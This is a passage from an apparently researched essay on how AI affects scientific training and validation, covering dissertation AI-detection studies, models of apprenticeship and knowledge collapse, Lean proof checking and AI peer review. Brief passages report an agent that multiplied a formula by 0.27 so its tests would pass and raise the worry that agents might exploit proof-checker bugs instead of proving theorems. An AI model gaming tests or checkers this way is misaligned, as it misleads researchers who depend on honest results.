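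Pangram seems to rarely mistake human writing for AI text. It flagged practically none of the dissertations from around 2019, when hardly anyone could have written one with a chatbot. In a smaller test, described in *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, a teacher named Reagle ran the program on 278 pieces of student writing from before ChatGPT's release, and it rated all of them as human. This suggests that the false-alarm rate is probably below about 1 percent. Neither check covers students who write their own drafts and ask a model to improve the English, which may be common among people writing in a second language. Pangram may also miss AI text that a student has thoroughly rewritten.

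Fewer than 5 percent of the 2026 dissertations disclose AI use, so more than four in five students whose dissertations contain AI writing did not mention it. They may not have thought they had to, since Gross and colleagues found few universities with policies that explicitly cover dissertations.

The same team later analysed philosophy dissertations at the request of Justin Weinberg, a philosopher who edits a news site for the profession. Weinberg (2026) reports in *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* that the share with AI writing was 1.3 percent in 2024, 7.8 percent in 2025 and 11.1 percent so far in 2026, although the last figure covers only about a quarter of the year's expected dissertations. He cautions that these numbers don't show how the students used AI.

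### Writing, careers and the ability to check

Gross and colleagues chose writing partly because they think it trains people to evaluate research. A student who has to state an idea precisely often discovers that the logic or the method fails. If a model writes the text, she and her supervisor may never find out. A scientist who edits her trainees' manuscripts writes in *In which generative AI interferes with scientific training* (Occam's Typewriter, 2026) that AI-polished drafts give her a false sense of security and make sloppy logic harder to find.

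The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind* sets out the opposite case, that a scientist who explains her reasoning to a chatbot may do much of the same thinking because she still has to put it into words. Gross and colleagues, for example, themselves disclose that Claude drafted parts of their discussion, which they then revised substantially. Few readers would conclude from this that they don't understand their own data.

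The bigger difficulty for the validator's dilemma is that AI-writing detectors such as Pangram don't show who did the research. Suppose one student spends five years building an instrument and analysing its data by hand, then has a model write her abstract. Another has an agent do his whole analysis, then writes the paper himself. Pangram will probably flag the first student's abstract and pass the second student's paper, even though the first student is much more likely to notice an error in someone else's measurement.

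The study also used LinkedIn profiles to track graduates' jobs. Graduates with AI writing in their dissertations were less likely than others from the same programme and year to go into academic research, and more likely to go into industry. According to 李, the differences were 17 and 16 percent respectively for graduates who had also been undergraduates in the United States. So if 40 in every 100 graduates without AI writing took academic jobs, about 33 in every 100 with it would. The link was weaker among graduates who had been undergraduates abroad.

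Careers are a poor proxy for the quality of training, though Gross and colleagues call them a "potential proxy". Gross suggests that students who already plan to leave academia may use AI more freely, because nobody in their next job will judge them on the dissertation. Industry also pays better and has more jobs. Most of the dissertations with AI writing date from 2025 or 2026, so the data cover little beyond first jobs. Scientists in industry check results too, sometimes with more at stake than a professor. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether AI writing harmed anyone's research ability.

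### Hands-on work

In a 2025 *Nature* survey of almost 3,800 doctoral students, 65 percent worried that AI weakens thinking, research and writing skills. *AI and the PhD student* also reports that 71 percent considered it acceptable to use AI tools to support their studies, though 81 percent did not fully trust the tools. *Charting the STEM PhD student landscape* (Kendall Powell, 2025) reports that only 15 percent of the respondents were studying in the United States, so this is largely a different population from the one Gross and colleagues studied. People also judge their own skills poorly, so the survey is better evidence of what students fear than of what has happened to their skills.

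In *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering Research Landscape*, Trinkenreich, Calefato and colleagues (2026) surveyed 457 people who had recently published in leading software engineering venues. Respondents used AI mostly for writing and the early stages of a project, and still did most of the methodological and analytical work themselves. Analysis is where a researcher would learn to catch errors, so this counts against the premise that AI is displacing that training. But the survey closed in September 2025, and many already felt pressure to use AI more.

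*Generative AI Use in Professional Graduate Thesis Writing* (2026), a small survey of students on professional graduate courses, gives a different impression. Of its 83 respondents, 79 had used AI for their thesis. Among those users, 61 percent had used it for data analysis and 62 percent to develop research questions or claims. Only 34 percent described it as a tool that wrote for them. The respondents were not doctoral scientists, and "used it for data analysis" could mean anything from asking what a statistical test does to handing over the dataset. Still, a study that looks only for AI-generated text would miss most of this use.

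None of these surveys recorded how many hours students spent at the bench or writing code, before AI or since, or how many students each laboratory took on, so they don't show whether hands-on work has declined, as many people fear. Testimony in the Data & Society essay on graduate students suggests how it could. The essay describes scientists who now try out an idea on an AI system instead of giving it to a student for a week or a month, so the student misses a chance to learn how to formulate a problem. It also mentions that some programmes have cut or paused admissions because of uncertain funding, so a fall in student numbers would not by itself show that AI had replaced anyone.

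AI can also change what students practise without reducing how much they practise, as laboratory robots did in synthetic biology. An ecology student in the same essay tracks fish around coral reefs with computer vision, which works unevenly underwater. She spends more and more of her time improving the software and less studying what the fish are doing. She told the essay's author, "I am an ecologist and I want to be an ecologist."

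Economists have better figures for other occupations. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which employment of early-career workers fell by about 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, while older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. Another study he cites found gains for young workers. He also describes surgeons who operate with robots and no longer need a trainee's help. A chief of surgery said of newly qualified surgeons, "They haven't had any experience doing it." This is close to the displacement premise, although a surgeon can see whether the trainee is doing the work.

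### Output now, costs later

The hypothetical astrophysics student's supervisor can spend many hours helping her make a galaxy measurement over a year, or have an agent do it overnight. If the student learns to do it herself, most of the benefit goes to other people, because she will probably leave after her doctorate and spend her career catching errors in somebody else's laboratory. If 40 groups share the benefit equally, her supervisor's group gets a fortieth of it but bears nearly all the burden of teaching her.

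The gain from AI is immediate. Kusumegi (2025) found that researchers who took up language models posted about 36 percent more papers on arXiv, 53 percent more on the biology server bioRxiv and 60 percent more on the social science server SSRN. This is an association, and the counts don't measure the papers' quality. But a laboratory that competes for grants and positions on the length of its publication list can hardly ignore such an increase. Gross and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI intensifies the competition for space in journals and conferences, and the competition pushes more people to use AI.

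Businesses have long faced a similar problem, which Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains with the economist Gary Becker's argument that a firm won't pay to teach general skills if a rival can hire the trainee away. Firms get round this by having juniors do useful work while they learn. A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, which covers the cost of training her. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses that income and a reason to train her. Doctoral students similarly do useful work for a professor while they train, such as cleaning data and debugging code.

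Ide modeled how automating entry-level work can raise output now but slow growth later. In the model, a novice does routine work for several experts, and her eventual skill is the higher of the best she saw among them and that of her own new idea. Automation reduces the number of experts she works with, so she is less likely to meet an outstanding one. Employers automate more entry-level work than is good for society, partly because novices have no money to pay for their own training. In Ide's more aggressive scenario, AI automates 30 percent of entry-level tasks, which gives a one-time 7 percent increase in output but slows annual growth by about 0.35 percentage points. The gain is gone within 20 years, and by 2100 output is 14 percent lower than it would have been without AI.

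Ide says this is an illustration, not a forecast. It leaves out any new ideas AI might produce, a harsh assumption to apply to science.

### When training stops paying

Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, ask when a senior professional still gains by training a junior. They assume that the junior can't afford to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later, so she instead works for less than the value of what she produces. As Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains, AI changes this bargain in two ways. It does the basic work almost for free, so juniors have less to offer in exchange for training. It also makes well-trained people more productive, so an advanced junior has more to learn and more to offer.

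The outcome depends on what Garicano and Rayo call the expertise leverage ratio, the output of a fully trained person divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI can end it.

A simplified version of the bargain shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a trainee's yearly output is x and a fully trained person's is F. The senior keeps everything the trainee produces for T years. She could leave at any time t and earn x a year for herself, so she stays only if finishing is worth at least as much. With an interest rate of r, that means

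x ≤ F*e*^(−r(T − t))

The senior wants her to produce as much as possible without leaving, so he teaches her just fast enough to keep x at this limit. The value to him of the whole training period, discounted to its start, is then TF*e*^(−rT). This is greatest when T = 1/r, in which case the trainee starts out producing F/*e*, about 37 percent of a trained person's output.

Suppose AI can do for free whatever a person with output z could do, so nobody wants a trainee below that level. If z is less than F/*e*, the old plan still works. If z is higher, the trainee has to start at z, with less left to learn, and training lasts only ln(F/z)/r years. The table shows the results when r is 20 percent.

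| F divided by z | Length of training | Senior's gain, in years of a trained person's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 or more | 5 years | 1.84 |
| 2 | 3.5 years | 1.73 |
| 1.2 | 11 months | 0.76 |

If the senior loses the equivalent of one year of a trained person's output by teaching, he will still take a trainee when the ratio is 2 but not when it is 1.2.

Two things could reverse the result in science. First, grants and fellowships support many doctoral students, so those students don't have to be useful to get trained. Second, AI may raise F faster than z. If the need premise is true, a scientist who catches AI's errors is worth much more than AI alone, and the ratio should be high. The dilemma would then partly correct itself, because the scarcer good checkers became, the more a laboratory would gain by training one. But the laboratory gains only if someone rewards it for being right.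 If funders and hiring committees mainly count papers, a student who stops bad papers from being published reduces her professor's output.

Rayo would prefer universities to teach more general principles, so that trainees start above AI's level. He thinks such knowledge also helps people judge AI's output, though the model doesn't test this.

### A model of knowledge collapse

Garicano and Rayo consider one senior and one junior. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model a whole community whose members learn from one another. Each person needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and particular knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. AI advises her only on her own case. Her own effort also teaches her mainly about that case, but it adds a little to the general knowledge that everyone uses later. She gains nothing from that addition,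 so she ignores it when she decides how hard to work.

The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of a person's estimate. Let X be the precision of general knowledge and Y that of particular knowledge. Then

Y = what she knew already + a × effort + accuracy of the AI

where a is how much she learns from a unit of effort. In the simplest case, her payoff is G(X) × G(Y) minus the cost of her effort, where G is the chance that an estimate is close enough to the truth. The multiplication matters, because it makes either kind of knowledge useless without the other. The next generation inherits

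X_next = 1 / [D + 1/(X + b × total effort)]

where b is how much effort adds to general knowledge and D is how fast that knowledge goes out of date.

When AI becomes more accurate, people have more particular knowledge and gain less from further effort, so they make less effort. At first they are better off. But the next generation then has less general knowledge, which makes particular knowledge less useful and effort less rewarding, so people cut back again. If a 1 percent fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by less than 4 percent, general knowledge settles at a lower level. If effort responds more strongly, there is a tipping point below which general knowledge dwindles to nothing. In that case, once AI is accurate enough, general knowledge dwindles to nothing from any starting point.

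Four is a high number, meaning that a 10 percent fall in the reward would cut effort by about a third. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, points out that this crucial quantity has not been measured. Acemoglu and colleagues note that professional standards, such as a minimum number of years of medical training, make effort less responsive to the reward. Doctoral programmes have similar requirements, which makes a complete collapse in science less likely, although a student can meet them while an agent does her analysis.

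Another objection in the critique is to the assumption that AI adds no general knowledge. That assumption no longer holds in mathematics, at least, where AI has resolved open conjectures. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a version of their model in which AI adds some general knowledge. General knowledge then stays above zero, but it can still fall a long way unless AI's contribution fully replaces human effort. They also find that knowledge is more resilient when more people pool what they learn, which science does unusually well.

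In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations and argues that including them would change its conclusions about stability. This seems a serious omission for science, where people learn from supervisors who trained decades earlier. But the overlap would not help much once those supervisors had retired.

The model also leaves out the problem of validation. The people in it know exactly how accurate their AI is and give its advice the right weight, so they never suffer from automation bias. If they could misjudge the AI's accuracy, its advice might harm them from the start. The model is useful for showing how sensible individual choices can reduce shared knowledge, but it can't predict whether anyone will catch a wrong measurement of galaxy clustering.

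### How a shortage of checkers would develop

Suppose a field has 1,000 people who can check its results competently. Each year 5 percent of them retire and 50 newly trained people join, so the number stays the same. Then training deteriorates, and only 25 newcomers a year can check results. After t years the field has 500 + 500 × 0.95^t checkers. The last column of the table shows what happens if the field restores the old standard after year 14.

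| Year | Checkers if 25 join each year | Checkers if 50 join again after year 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 887 | 887 |
| 10 | 799 | 799 |
| 14 | 744 | 744 |
| 20 | 679 | 812 |
| 28 | 619 | 875 |

The number eventually approaches 500, but it falls by only 25 in the first year, which hardly anyone would notice. Even that drop would be delayed, because a student who starts a doctorate today won't join the pool for about five years. In the meantime, AI appears to work very well, partly because many of its users developed their judgement before it existed. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* makes the same argument about the wider economy.

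Recovery is slow too. In the example, 14 years after the field restores its training, it has regained only about half of its loss. The exact timing depends on the assumption that people of every age are equally likely to retire. If everyone instead worked for exactly 20 years, the field would fall to 650 checkers by year 14 and 500 by year 20.

The amount of work to check could matter more than the number of checkers. If the number of results in a field grows by 10 percent a year, it will be 3.8 times as large after 14 years. Each of the 744 remaining checkers would then have 5.1 times as much to check as before. Even if training had never deteriorated and the field still had all 1,000 checkers, each would have 3.8 times as much. Good training alone would not be enough, and the field would have to find faster ways of checking or leave more of its results unchecked.

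## Formal proof checking in mathematics

AI systems now write mathematical proofs faster than anyone can read them, but a computer program can often confirm every step much more quickly than a person could. Checking a proof this way doesn't require the skill to find proofs or even to follow them, so people who lose those skills can still do this part of the work. Someone still has to judge whether the statement the program checked is the one they meant to prove, which can take a great deal of expertise.

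### How a proof assistant works

As Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, a formal proof reduces every step to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. It has so many steps that people leave the checking to software called a proof assistant. Mathematicians most often use Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013.

A theorem in Lean has a name, a statement and a proof. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* begins with a very simple one:

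`theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl`

In Lean, the proof of 1 + 1 = 2 is the single word `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", which works because both sides evaluate to the same value.

To check that 1 + 1 = 2, Lean needs a definition of addition. It builds the natural numbers from 0 and an operation S that gives the next number, so 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)). Addition has two rules: a + 0 = a, and a + S(b) = S(a + b). By the second rule, S(0) + S(0) equals S(S(0) + 0). By the first, S(0) + 0 is S(0), so the total is S(S(0)), which is 2.

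A statement about every number needs a different kind of proof. Lean can't prove that 0 + n = n by trying every value of n, so the author uses induction. The first rule shows that the statement holds for n = 0. If it holds for some n, then 0 + S(n) = S(0 + n) = S(n), so it holds for the next number too. Lean checks both parts and accepts the theorem. Proofs of famous theorems consist of similar steps, plus references to theorems that Lean has already accepted.

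Lean uses a small program called the kernel to accept or reject proofs. Suppose a proof replaces −(a − b) with −a − b. When a is 5 and b is 2, the first expression is −3 and the second is −7. No rule allows that replacement, so the kernel rejects the proof, even if the mistake is millions of lines into it.

The kernel checks a proof in the same way whether it came from a professor, a student or a language model working by trial and error. In their MIT lecture notes, *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) treat an accepted proof as a certificate, like the factors that let anyone confirm a factorisation with one multiplication. A reader who trusts the kernel and understands the statement can therefore believe the theorem without following the proof.

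Formal proofs used to be too laborious for everyday research. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and has about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. It has 13 million lines, which would have taken 520 years of work at the Kepler project's pace. This comparison overstates the AI's speed advantage, because its code can be longer than necessary. Pruning later cut an AI system's formalisation of a proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

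### Can the kernel be wrong?

Formal proof checking depends on the kernel, so a bug in it could let a false theorem through. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, describes how AI models became very good at finding such bugs that year. People also began to worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless told to.

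Lean can export a proof so that other programs can check it. Breitner counts 36 such checkers. Different people wrote them, sometimes in different programming languages, so they are unlikely to share a bug. Physicists often lack such an independent second method. Breitner also wrote a checker, `con-leche`, that has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. Errors in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, are now probably the smallest risk in a formal proof.

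A proof can also pass because its author has left something out. Lean lets authors write `sorry` in place of a proof they have not finished, and accepts later proofs that rely on it. They can also add axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, rests on three standard axioms, and that one command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. A beginner can run that command to check whether a theorem depends on any other axioms.

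### True theorems that mean something else

The harder problem is that a person has to judge whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Subtraction of natural numbers is a well-known trap. In Lean, the result must also be a natural number, so Lean defines 3 − 4 as 0. A user can therefore prove that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n, although for ordinary integers the answer is always −1.

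Suppose someone wants to prove that two counts, a and b, never differ by more than 1, and writes this in Lean as a − b ≤ 1, with a and b as natural numbers. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers never goes below 0, so if a is 3 and b is 1,000, then a − b is 0 and the inequality holds. The kernel would correctly accept a proof of this statement, but the proof would not show that the counts are within 1 of each other. The statement should have used integers and an absolute value.

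Contradictory hypotheses cause another kind of empty theorem. For example, no infinite sequence of natural numbers can be strictly increasing and stay below 100, so one can prove that every such sequence contains only primes, and also that it contains none. The contradiction is obvious here, but in real work it may be hidden across several definitions. A good precaution is to prove that at least one object satisfies the hypotheses.

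Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has taught many colleagues to use Lean, gives another example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Buzzard's formal version looks right, but it lets a, b and c be any natural numbers. In Lean those include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. An AI system could quickly disprove it and appear to have disproved Fermat's Last Theorem.

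AI systems have also solved easier problems than the ones people had in mind. In November 2025 Aristotle, a system built by Harmonic, proved in Lean one form of problem 124 in an online collection of Paul Erdős's unsolved problems. The problem is about writing large numbers as sums of powers. Erdős had posed it in more than one form, and the one Aristotle proved was much easier because it allowed 1 as a power, while the harder form remained open. The proof was correct, but only someone who knew the problem's history could tell how much of the problem Aristotle had solved.

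Buzzard says someone who knows both Lean and the mathematics can usually compare the two statements easily. But some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. One draft Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, uses more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, because Mathlib does not yet define all the objects involved.

The classification of finite simple groups is a more extreme case. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of the symmetries that mathematicians study, and the theorem lists all of them, including 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof in 2026. About 5,600 lines of its AI-generated library contain the definitions that matter, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those of the sporadic groups. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement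 is right. A bad definition would probably have left some group off the list, which would have made the theorem false and impossible to prove. That reasoning is good, but it might not rule out an extra group on the list. If the theorem is just that every finite simple group is on the list, it would still be true with an extra one.

| What people still have to do | What can go wrong | What it takes |
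|---|---|---|
| Compare the formal statement with the claim | The code proves a special case, or an easier problem | Ability to read Lean, and knowledge of the original problem |
| Check the definitions | A familiar symbol has an unfamiliar meaning, or no object satisfies the hypotheses | Expertise in that area of mathematics |
| Check the axioms and look for gaps | The author has assumed what needed proving | Very little, since software lists them |
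| Judge importance | The theorem is true but nobody needs it | Knowledge of what the field is trying to find out |
| Understand the proof | Nobody can explain why the theorem holds or use its ideas elsewhere | Roughly what it takes to do research in the area |

A result's importance can depend on a single hypothesis. Scientific American reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can "blow up", meaning the fluid's speed becomes infinite. Hales lists the formal result as blowup "with forcing", meaning an outside force acts on the fluid. Whether a fluid can blow up without one is a different question, and people can't use the kernel to decide which of the two they should care about.

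### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. The company reports in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. At a week per manuscript, one expert would need almost 14 years to referee them all.

By Buzzard's count, about 45 percent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that 42 percent had a complete formal proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, many of the statements were still unconfirmed, although Buzzard had no reason to expect them to fail.

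Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the manuscript's Corollary 5.4. Although Buzzard calls that an impressive achievement in itself, Lean's kernel has not checked the proof of the full conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that it had, though a reader could easily have assumed so.

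OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. None of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence that formalisation works, because all three withdrawals came from one error, and since more than half of the manuscripts had no code, the error would probably have been in one of those anyway. A better argument is that a kernel rejects sign errors, as in the example of −(a − b). Leech and colleagues mention 14 other manuscripts that needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level.

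The difference between what a paper claims and what Lean has checked came up again in December. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is that any space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure, which determines how calculus works on it. One exception, called an exotic sphere, would disprove it. OpenAI posted six papers claiming that infinitely many exotic spheres exist. Lean accepted a proof for one, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains. That is enough to disprove the conjecture, but checking the claim that there are infinitely many still requires a human referee or more code.

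### Proofs that came before explanations

OpenAI found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October 2026 and had formalized it in Lean by the next day. The conjecture, which dates from 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus. It implies several other well-known conjectures, including the Kakeya conjecture about how little space is needed to turn a needle around. A human referee might have needed months to become confident in such a proof.

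OpenAI waited until 26 October to publish it. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data", an unusual term for a finished proof of a famous conjecture, and says OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups of mathematicians to make sense of them. Establishing that the proof was correct had taken a day, and OpenAI was treating the work of understanding it as a separate project for other people.

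In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed what is now called the Riemann hypothesis, that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. If they do, the number of primes below a given size stays very close to a known estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge published no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. He instead released 17 million lines of Lean. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read them all.

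The people who develop Lean and Mathlib confirmed the proof the next day, using four questions that Buzzard had published the week before. They describe how in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

- Does the formal statement match the informal one? Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had carefully checked.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
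- Does it prove that statement? Two programs compared the theorem in Alpöge's library with the one in Mathlib and found that they were identical.
- Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several independent checkers, including `con-leche`.

The Riemann hypothesis is therefore a theorem. Alpöge's library also covers a generalisation to related functions, but the endorsement was for the classical hypothesis (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

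The people who did the checking needed expertise in Lean and very large computers, but they didn't have to understand the argument. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's Fermat proof, his own machine ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him one with 96 processor cores. The number theorists had finished their part before the proof existed, by approving the statement in Mathlib. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), a German report, points out that this prior approval also prevented Alpöge from wording the statement to suit his proof. So a few experts can check a statement once, and then anyone can rely on it. Experts have not yet done that work for the Hodge conjecture and the sporadic groups.

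By late November the proof still had no full human explanation, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not yet recognised it (Radar Digital, *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean*, 2026). According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to extract the ideas from the proof.

For some mathematicians, that delay means they don't yet fully know the theorem. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He would have to study a proof himself before saying he knew it was true. The quantum computing theorist Henry Yuen reacted similarly when OpenAI proved a stronger version of a theorem he had proved in 2016. In *On OpenAI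 and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes the proof is correct, partly because it reportedly has a Lean version, but says he needs time to digest it.

Mathematicians relied on authority long before Lean. Most number theorists believe theorems whose proofs they have never read, because they trust the colleagues who refereed them. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck", since nobody can personally verify every result. Trusting a kernel whose results 36 other programs can check seems safer than trusting two referees. But mathematicians lose the understanding that at least the referees, and usually the author, used to have.

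This loss mainly affects understanding, which the validator's dilemma does not strictly cover, but it could later affect validation too. Somebody has to write and check the definitions for the next conjecture, and people probably learn to do that by working with the objects in question. If AI writes both the proofs and the libraries of definitions, fewer people will have had reason to examine those definitions closely. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) include some of the people who know the most about how Mathlib's definitions are made. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, they are optimistic about AI but warn that a rushed attempt to formalise everything would more likely do "lasting damage" than merely waste resources.

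### Proofs about software

A computer program is also a precise object, so people can prove theorems about it. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take years. The best-known example, a proof for the operating system core seL4, took 20 person-years.

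Programmers normally look for crashes by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs. An input of only 100 bytes has about 10²⁴¹ possible values, so fuzzing can never try them all. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic turned existing fuzzing tests into formal statements, and that Claude then proved the test programs would not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. The proofs fill about 180 million lines in Rocq, another proof assistant. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

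These guarantees are strong, but they apply only to test programs compiled for one family of chips, RISC-V, and rule out only memory errors, in which a program reads or writes where it shouldn't. A program without memory errors can still compute the wrong answer, for example by using the wrong formula to measure galaxy clustering.

A broader statement can leave gaps too. In early 2026 an AI system translated zlib, a widely used compression program, into Lean and proved it correct for every possible input, as de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean*. According to a theorem in slides from Lean (2026), "correct" here means that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. Users care about this property most, but it doesn't require the compressed version to be smaller. A program that copied its input unchanged in both directions would satisfy an equivalent theorem.

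In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that because AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part is now choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. Their employer sells this kind of expertise, but mathematicians have had the same experience. These choices may be harder for software, because a new program may have no agreed description of what it should do, whereas mathematicians have been refining the definition of a prime number for more than two thousand years.

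### Why a proof can't settle an empirical claim

Every formal proof derives a conclusion from assumptions. In mathematics the assumptions are a few axioms that nearly everyone accepts. An empirical claim also depends on facts about the world, which a proof checker cannot verify. A scientist can add those facts as hypotheses, but then the theorem is relevant only to the extent that they are true.

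In brain imaging, for example, someone could have proved in Lean that the formulas for cluster inference give the promised rate of false positives if the noise in the scans has the assumed shape. Even if the proof had been flawless, the software would still have reported too many false clusters. Only a test on real scans, like the one Eklund and colleagues ran, could show that the assumption was wrong.

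The A-Lab's analysis had a similar weakness. A proof could guarantee that the software had found the best fit among the crystal structures it tried, but not that it had tried the right ones.

Theoretical physics lies between mathematics and laboratory science, because much of the work is deduction. A proof assistant would have rejected the steps that Claude asserted without proof in Schwartz's calculation. But if Claude had entered its borrowed central formula as an assumption, Lean could have accepted everything that followed. Schwartz, or somebody who knew as much about the C-parameter, would still have had to notice that the assumption was wrong.

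Formal methods could nonetheless take over some checks that now require an expert. Nguyen's agent multiplied part of a formula by 0.27 to make its tests pass. If Nguyen had first written the theory in a formal language and required a proof that the code computed it, the agent could not have added that factor unnoticed. Writing the theory down would have required the same knowledge of physics, but only once, and other groups could have reused his work.

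The student with the galaxy measurement could benefit in the same way. An agent might prove that her program counts every pair of galaxies in the catalogue correctly and applies the standard formula. She could then stop worrying about bugs in that part of the code. But the catalogue may be missing faint galaxies hidden by the glare of bright stars, which would change the clustering signal. She could make the catalogue's completeness a hypothesis of the theorem, but to find out whether it is true, she would have to learn how the catalogue was made from the telescope's observations.

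## Whether AI systems can check each other's results

The student could also ask a second AI system to look for mistakes in her measurement. If such checks were reliable enough, she would not have to find the mistakes herself, and the need premise, which holds that people must be able to catch machines' errors, would be false. Critics of the premise can add that human checkers have never been very good, and that machines already do better on some tasks.

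### What human referees miss

Medical editors have planted errors in papers to measure how many of them reviewers miss. In a 2008 experiment, Sara Schroter and colleagues inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three reports of clinical trials. They removed the authors' names and asked 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* to take part (*A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*). The reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3 of the nine major errors, depending on the paper (*Keep calm and carry on*). In 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues had reported that *BMJ* reviewers noticed an average of two out of eight planted weaknesses.

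*Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* reports that training and mentoring schemes for referees have had little effect, and suggests that by the time researchers start refereeing it may be too late to teach them.

These figures understate a little what referees can catch. A referee who finds two fatal flaws may see no point in listing the others, and journals usually ask more than one referee. If three referees each found 30 percent of the errors, and their misses were independent, together they would find about 66 percent and still miss a third.

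Paying referees well may not be enough to keep them ahead of AI. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, describes a Harvard working paper by Gary King and Steven Worthington. They took 134 reviews that well-paid experts had written of 124 manuscripts and had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same manuscripts. GPT-5.5 (another company's model) and three former journal editors then judged the reviews with authorship hidden. Both the model and the editors rated Claude's reviews better in the large majority of comparisons, and Claude's reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. But nobody knew how many errors the manuscripts contained, so the comparison doesn't show whether Claude or the experts missed fewer of them. Dolan also mentions a study of 119 manuscripts at *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed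 and varied points than ChatGPT.

### A model that corrected the experts

For some calculations, the best models are now more reliable than the people who would check their work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 research-level problems in theoretical physics whose answers nobody had published. One problem requires adapting equations for a five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions and writing a program to solve them, which took one of the physicists who had derived the original equations about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to run code, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of under $3 each.

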